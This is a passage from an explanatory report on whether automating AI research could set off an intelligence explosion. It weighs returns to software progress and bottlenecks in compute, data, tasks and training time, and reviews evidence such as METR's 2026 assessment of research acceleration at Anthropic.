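Depending on which of these figures is right, the loop would do anything from fade quickly to accelerate sharply. The figures differ only because they use different estimates of software progress.

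Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways to use tools. They also measure how many AI researchers a developer could run, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, more capable systems could speed up research by more than the model assumes.

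Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI has already taken over. In the model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is borderline. The acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether it occurs.

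The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noah Smith's account on Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. This is a reason for doubt, but rising costs don't show whether the loop would accelerate or fade, because in the model each doubling takes more research either way. To rebut the claim that a fully automated loop would accelerate, the data would have to show that ideas get harder to find too quickly for the extra researchers to compensate.

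### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim depends on implausible assumptions about growth, and one of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find.

The best-known evidence for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom and colleagues found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

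This is strong evidence that β is above 0 for chips, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. If chip density doubled every two years for forty years, it doubled 20 times. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, so this rough calculation gives an r of nearly 5. If chips could have done the research themselves, progress might have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. The figure is too high for a loop that relies on labour alone, because chip researchers also had more and better equipment, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower if only labour grows. They also warn that economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year, so the models may not hold at the speeds of an intelligence explosion.

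Thorstad's objection is stronger against the claim he targets than against step 4. For systems to become orders of magnitude more intelligent, the loop would probably have to stay strong through many doublings, but a loop that faded after a few years might be enough for step 4.

Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Fort and co-authors, who examined more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per research dollar. This may contradict Bloom and colleagues less than it seems to, because firms could produce more ideas while each idea improved their products by a smaller percentage. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviews the debate and finds considerable agreement that, on one way of measuring, a constant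 amount of research does not produce constant progress. In the model of automated AI research, β also concerns percentage improvements, so firms' patents are less relevant to it than the work by Bloom and colleagues.

### Loops outside software

Another reply is that progress elsewhere in the economy could offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the absolute rate of improvement by 0.7% in that sector and by 0.4% in the other. If only one sector improved, its percentage growth would slow. But if both improve by 1%, the absolute rate in each rises by 1.1%, so their percentage growth can accelerate.

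The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within AI companies, which use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years.

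This answers the objection that diminishing returns in software alone must end the acceleration. It is much weaker evidence that an explosion is coming, because the simulation assumes that AI can do all of the software research. Loops that go through hardware are slower. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An acceleration that had to wait for new factories would give people more time to find and correct faults than one that ran on existing chips.

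## What could stop the loop even if research is automated

If loops through new factories take years, a fast acceleration has to come from software running on chips that developers already own. The simplest model of the software loop assumes that automated researchers need only chips to run on, so whether progress speeds up depends only on r. Real research also needs computing power for experiments, data to train on and time for training runs to finish. It may also include tasks that AI can't do, so people would still be needed after most of the work is automated. Any of these could hold progress back even if r is above 1.

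### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it by training a model. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would have more ideas, but they could not run a million times as many tests. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 0.5 and labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to computing power, developers will raise the ratio of labour to computing power by only about 5%.

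Suppose labour L and computing power K have equal weight in research, with an elasticity of 0.5. Research output is then

Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L).

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. With K fixed, raising L to 3 gives an output of 1.5, raising it to 9 gives 1.8, and raising it to 99 gives 1.98. Output never more than doubles, however much labour grows.

The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling for several elasticities, again with equal weights.

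| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labour can multiply output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | about 32 |
| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Economists' estimates for labour and capital in other industries mostly imply that research could speed up by a factor of at most 2 to 100. Even a ceiling of 6 would let developers make a year's progress in about two months at first. But once research effort reached the ceiling, it would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

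An elasticity of exactly 1 removes the ceiling but still weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing power. With that share, a 10% increase in labour alone raises research effort by only about 3%, and r falls to a third of its usual value. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, so the loop would fade.

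### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research computing power to staff changed as renting chips became much cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards computing power would suggest that the two are easy to substitute for each other.

Their first specification uses labour and raw computing power as inputs. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour readily replaces computing power and that experiments would not hold back the loop. The second specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its largest models, and it gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero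 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because the largest models kept growing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power for research and its largest model takes 1,000 units to train, so it can run one full-scale experiment. A few years later it has 10,000 units, but its largest model takes 10,000 to train, so it can still run only one. The research input has grown tenfold under the first specification and has not grown under the second. Full-scale experiments have also become more expensive relative to staff, yet developers spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, which suggests that staff could not easily replace such experiments.

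The data are too weak to choose between the specifications. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. With equal weights, the ceiling would then be about 300, so the loop could run for a long time before reaching it.

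Tom Davidson of Forethought gives several reasons to expect computing power to matter less in AI research than in manufacturing. Most estimates from other industries are based on adding more workers, whereas automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. Those estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, far less than it would in an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

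Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but this doesn't help if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because developers use the same efficiency gains to build more capable models. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. He estimated a 10% to 40% chance of an extreme software explosion, which he defined as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training computing power, within a year and without new hardware.

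### Gains that appear only at large scale

Davidson's reply assumes that the measured improvement in algorithms came from better ideas and would have continued without more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements one at a time from a small model to see how much each had contributed. Most made training less than twice as efficient, and everything they tested made it less than ten times as efficient in total. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

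Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the computing power that a typical notable model used in 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 350. That switch and one other change account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

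The other change shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small models to work out how developers should divide extra computing power between larger models and more training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the recommended split gave too little to data. The resulting inefficiency was small at the scales the OpenAI researchers had tested but grew at larger ones, reaching a factor of nearly four by 2023. Chan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments. They can, but only larger experiments revealed the error in the 2020 extrapolation.

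These findings weaken the argument that progress continued while full-scale experiments became scarcer, because some of that progress may have depended on the additional chips. Chan and colleagues took the 4.5-month doubling time in their projection from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). That paper's main method assumes that gains are the same at every scale, and the paper leaves direct tests of this assumption to future work.

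However, even if computing power were fixed, automated researchers would have today's very large stock of chips, and a discovery as important as the transformer would bring its full benefit at that scale immediately. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most about 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They did not study improvements after 2023, including reasoning models. Their results make a software-only acceleration less likely than the historical trend suggests, but don't rule it out.

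The most useful evidence would be how often a method that works best in a small test also works best in a very large one. If it nearly always does, automated researchers can learn a lot from the chips they already have. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly, and giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how many improvements each group finds. Only a few companies could afford to run the largest tests.

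### Data

Language models learned mainly from text that people had already written. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, models can produce much of their own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. In biology, checking can take much longer. If a program takes one second to check an answer, a single computer can check about 600,000 in a week, while a laboratory may wait a week for one batch of cells to grow. Running many batches at once gives more results, but a model still has to wait for them before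 it can learn what to try next.

AI research has both kinds of problem. A program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but a developer may learn whether a training method improves the largest models only after a long, expensive training run. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online publication Transformer, describes a disagreement about the harder part. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks AI will need data that nobody has recorded, such as how people coordinate dozens of research projects or run an enormous computing cluster. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described their work, collecting enough data and learning to use it would take many months.

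Davidson expects AI to find a more efficient way to learn. People need far less data than current systems do (a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours), so he infers that a better learning algorithm is possible. With such an algorithm, AI might need only a small amount of new data for each field. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new approaches of this kind. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says this work already depends on scarce experts.

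To test whether a lack of data would stop the loop, researchers could take a system trained mostly in fields where answers can be checked automatically and measure how much real-world data it needs to become expert in a field where they can't. If the amount fell sharply with each generation of systems, data would probably cause only a short delay. If every new field needed another large set of human examples, AI could become extremely good at programming and mathematics years before it could do the same in biology or management.

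### Tasks that resist automation

Some research tasks may stay out of AI's reach however many copies developers run. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. If the robot can reach a share h of the apples, the share left on the tree is

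h × e<sup>−(H + A)</sup> + (1 − h) × e<sup>−H</sup>,

where H and A are the effort of people and robots, each multiplied by how quickly they find apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them within a robot's reach. If the robot picks half of those, 70 apples remain on the tree. The same amount of work again leaves 55, and unlimited work leaves the 40 that the robot can't reach. If people had already picked half the apples at every height, the robot could eventually leave only 20, because people would have removed half of the high ones. Earlier work by people therefore lets the robot get further, but a second robot with the same reach would find very little left to pick.

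The model predicts that progress will jump when a better AI system arrives, then return to the earlier human pace, leaving research permanently ahead of where it would have been. In the standard models, by contrast, better AI speeds up research for as long as it remains in use. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that by March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied program by as much as a person could in about a week to a month. They also estimated that running an agent twice would not double the gain.

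Their evidence includes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Over about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they shortened training by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, a method invented by people cut the time by 21%, while two later contributions from AI saved around 1% each. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because most of the easy savings had already been found by then. In another case, an AI system wrote a version of a program used in predicting protein structures that beat the best human version by more than 15%.

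More capable systems will find improvements that earlier ones could not. Cunningham and Shetty accept that the loop could sustain itself if each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do led to more than one further doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements are just too hard for each generation to find. In September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced people could finish in hours or days.

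### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The apple-picking model assumes that robots are plentiful. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops that assumption and considers both whether AI can do the work, which depends on capability, and whether developers will have enough AI labour, which depends on efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the usual model of the loop describes an explosion in the amount of labour, and that researchers have yet to model an explosion in intelligence itself.

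Making AI more efficient isn't enough to sustain the loop, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to only about 6 times what people would produce alone. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. Making AI more capable isn't sufficient by itself either, because it doesn't increase the amount of AI labour. If a developer's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, teaching the AI new tasks only spreads that work over more of the research.

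Tadepalli estimated how fast capability is improving by combining the growth in METR's task lengths with data on how long different tasks take people. On his central estimate, each doubling of the task length automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do, which would cut the human share from 40% to 16%. He then calculated a return for each kind of progress, which must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The loop sustained itself in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs.

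Tadepalli therefore expects a shortage of AI labour to be the more likely limit, while Cunningham and Shetty expect a shortage of ability. The disagreement depends on what makes a research task hard. Tadepalli assumes that a system able to do tasks of a certain length can do every shorter task too. If some short tasks need an insight that AI lacks, he has overestimated how quickly the human share will shrink. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so a shortage of either could still be a limit even if the return were above 1.

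Developers could help settle both questions by publishing more data. For efficiency, they could report how much computing power their best models need to reach a fixed score, and how that amount changes. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself. For capability, they could record which tasks people still do and whether people stop doing them as models improve. If people were still doing the same few tasks after several generations of models, the apple-picking account would look much stronger.

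### Time

Some steps take time however many researchers are available. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation must finish training before it can help build the next, there can be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be very fast if the gains were large. Four generations that each doubled software efficiency would multiply it by 16 in a year, and four that each improved it tenfold would multiply it by 10,000. But progress would accelerate only if the gains from each generation kept growing, because the generations could not come any faster.

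Developers can get around this limit by continuing to improve a model after its initial training, or by using better methods to train it in less time. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten both training runs and experiments. But a developer can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to make the model more capable. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the developer can train an equally capable model in six weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months training a more capable one.

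Some research steps also have to happen in order. Ho and Whitfill observe that in the standard model, enough researchers could improve software without limit almost immediately, whereas real researchers would have to wait for one experiment before designing the next. They describe an alternative model by the economist Philip Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve. This alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Useful evidence would include the time between successive generations of AI models and how much of each improvement required a new training run. If the time between generations kept shrinking without the gains getting smaller, training time would not be much of an obstacle.

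The bottlenecks would affect an acceleration in different ways, depending on how tightly each one binds.

| Bottleneck | Prevents acceleration | Delays it | Caps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | If experiments must grow with the largest models and labour can't replace them | If researchers first need time to learn to work with smaller experiments | At a high speed, if the elasticity is only slightly below 1 |
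| Data | Only if AI research itself depends on data that AI can't produce | In fields that wait for physical experiments or scarce experts | In fields where people can't supply examples good enough to learn from |
| Tasks AI can't do | If AI's reach grows too slowly from one generation to the next | Until a more capable system arrives | At a level set by the work left to people |
| Cost of AI labour | If the return to efficiency research stays below 1 | Until developers have more chips | When software approaches the limits of the hardware |
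| Time | If gains per generation stop growing and training runs can't get shorter | By the length of each necessary training run | At a fixed number of generations a year |

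## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The companies that build leading models already use them for research, so if a feedback loop exists, it should appear there first. By the end of 2026, published estimates of AI's effect on technical work ranged from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure, though they also cover different people and models.

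### Four measures

| Measure | Question | A reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of a company's new code does AI write? | Over 80% at Anthropic |
| Researcher productivity | How much more does a person get done with AI than without it? | 12 times, in staff polls at Anthropic |
| Pace of capability gains | How fast are the models improving, compared with before? | 1.9 times at Anthropic |
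| AI's part in the acceleration | How much of the faster improvement is due to AI? | About 80% at Anthropic |

The two 80% figures are unrelated. Step 4 of the risk argument depends on the last measure, and AI can write a large share of a company's code while hardly affecting how fast the company's models improve.

Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code, and its engineers now finish in one day the coding that used to take two days of a five-day week. They do five days' work in four, so their productivity rises by 25%. If research output is the square root of labour times computing power, that raises research output by 12%. If research accounts for half of the improvement in the company's models, and growing computing power for the other half, the models improve only about 6% faster.

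### What developers and researchers report

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* summarizes a 2025 METR trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That result is now out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The size of the speedup was hard to measure, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes the speedup look smaller than it is.

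The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because most later figures are self-reports. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to make ten unneeded charts has worked faster without producing much more of value. METR considers such surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

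Counting code avoids this problem but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, still infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

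Kwa's inference depends on a line of code being as useful as it was before 2025. If code and other work matter equally, and combine as labour and computing power did in the example above, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer programs to do the same job, or programs that people would not have bothered to write. If the amount of useful code has only doubled, output rises by a factor of about 1.4.

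Larger claims are harder to believe when spelled out. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI assistance but its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

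The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the whole company.

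OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a question that makes exaggeration less likely. *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents produce about as much as 100 without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. The median answer to a separate question about computing power was 30% of the team's total. OpenAI and Anthropic use different models, so the answers need not match, but the models are unlikely to account for the whole difference between 1.7 and 12.

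### What agents do without help

OpenAI also estimated that the share of research tasks agents finished on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

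Anthropic's figures are higher. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so a 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

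Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, because they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* forecast implied.

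One extrapolation shows how far performance on ordinary research can fall short of what benchmarks suggest. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on a capability index into a task length, and concluded that the model should complete 87-hour tasks half the time. If that carried over to ordinary research, the best models should find tasks of four to eight hours easy. Yet six months later, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of them. OpenAI's models differ from Mythos Preview, but probably not by enough to explain the shortfall.

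Naam's objection is strong against predictions that AI will soon do months of research unsupervised, but weaker against the claim that AI is speeding research up. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if the researcher can easily spot failures and the agent can try again.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For most of 2026, the only estimates of AI's effect on the overall pace of research at a leading company came from the company itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

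In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests could no longer measure further improvements. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that in September Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

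From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined the question from inside the company. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thought the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

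METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

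All these findings concern well-specified tasks, and the public can't check the reasoning behind some of the most important ones. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's own team had some disagreements and uncertainties. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's article of the same title (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

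Anthropic had reason to want a high figure, which might impress investors before a stock market listing, but also reason to want a low one, because a high figure would trigger commitments under its safety policy. METR concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

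Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

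On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the statement to investors is partly a forecast, so it adds less to METR's measurement than it may seem to.

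### Other causes of faster progress

Models can improve faster for reasons other than feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives three possible explanations for Mythos Preview's unusually high scores in the spring. The result might have been a fluke, Anthropic might only have caught up after lagging behind, or the company might have made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggested that it was also about five times larger.

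Three later, unreleased models in METR's data, which finished training between July and October, make a fluke less likely. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, which one could still argue from the public models alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. Some of the measured acceleration may therefore have been a one-time gain from a larger model.

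Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also depends on the choice of models and benchmarks.

| Data or method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 after the jump |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
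| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Every estimate in the table is above 1, but under some of them AI could have contributed much less. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. If the rise was only from 1 to 1.4, the same share would have raised it to about 1.3.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed to the acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought such causes might have started it but could not explain how long it had lasted. That is reasonable for a burst of hiring, but less convincing for a new training method, which developers may spend a year or more learning to exploit.

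Reinforcement learning is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. It works best where a program can check the answers, and METR acknowledges that its index measures easily checked tasks and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. If better reinforcement learning raised these scores more than it raised other abilities, the index would rise faster even with no feedback from AI. The public part of METR's evidence does not rule this out, though the redacted part may. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

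### What a doubling would imply

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. Since training compute was not growing any faster, the whole speedup must have come from software. If each had contributed half of the earlier pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

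If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, labour must rise by the square of the increase in software progress, so a two- to threefold increase in progress requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the present increase in labour is about 10 times, as if each researcher had ten working days for every one that passes. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many it hired.

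She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report, but the agreement is weak support because METR gave the polls so little weight. Her calculation also gives anyone who finds a tenfold gain unbelievable a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling. The gain needed is even larger if labour matters less than computing power. If labour's share is one-third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, labour would have to rise by the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times.

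Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He changed his mind a lot about the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability had apparently brought a big increase in labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second. A doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but the shortage could still become serious later. The third stage looks somewhat stronger, because some progress came from AI research becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

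The doubling is also compatible with Naam's September estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because a weak loop can speed up progress while still depending on more people and chips every year. The staff polls allow a rough check. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year. If reported productivity doubled in four months, the models gained about 10 points, and each point added about 7% to productivity. That is roughly half the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated as the threshold for self-sustaining growth. If the doubling took only two months, each point added about 15%, which is at the threshold. This check can't settle the matter, because it relies on polls that METR considered very weak and treats the two indices as equivalent.

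Some sceptical claims have failed this year. The 2025 trial is no longer a reason to think that AI slows technical work down. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is below METR's central estimate and mostly below the range METR considered plausible. The claim that limited computing power for experiments prevents any large acceleration is also hard to defend, unless one rejects METR's view of the cause.

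The claim that AI can't yet do research without people has not been refuted. McCandlish summarised METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor, though it might be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very sceptical of Anthropic's motives, quotes his essay.

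### What would count against a strengthening loop

If the loop is getting stronger, progress should keep speeding up as models improve, even if computing power grows no faster than before. A rise of much more than 29 points in Anthropic's index over the next year would support the claim that the loop is strengthening. If the index rose by about 29 points again, AI's growing help would only be making up for new ideas becoming harder to find. A return to about 15 points, roughly the earlier rate, would suggest that AI had given research a one-time push, as Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts. A fall like that over several generations of models, while researchers relied more and more on AI, would rebut the claim.

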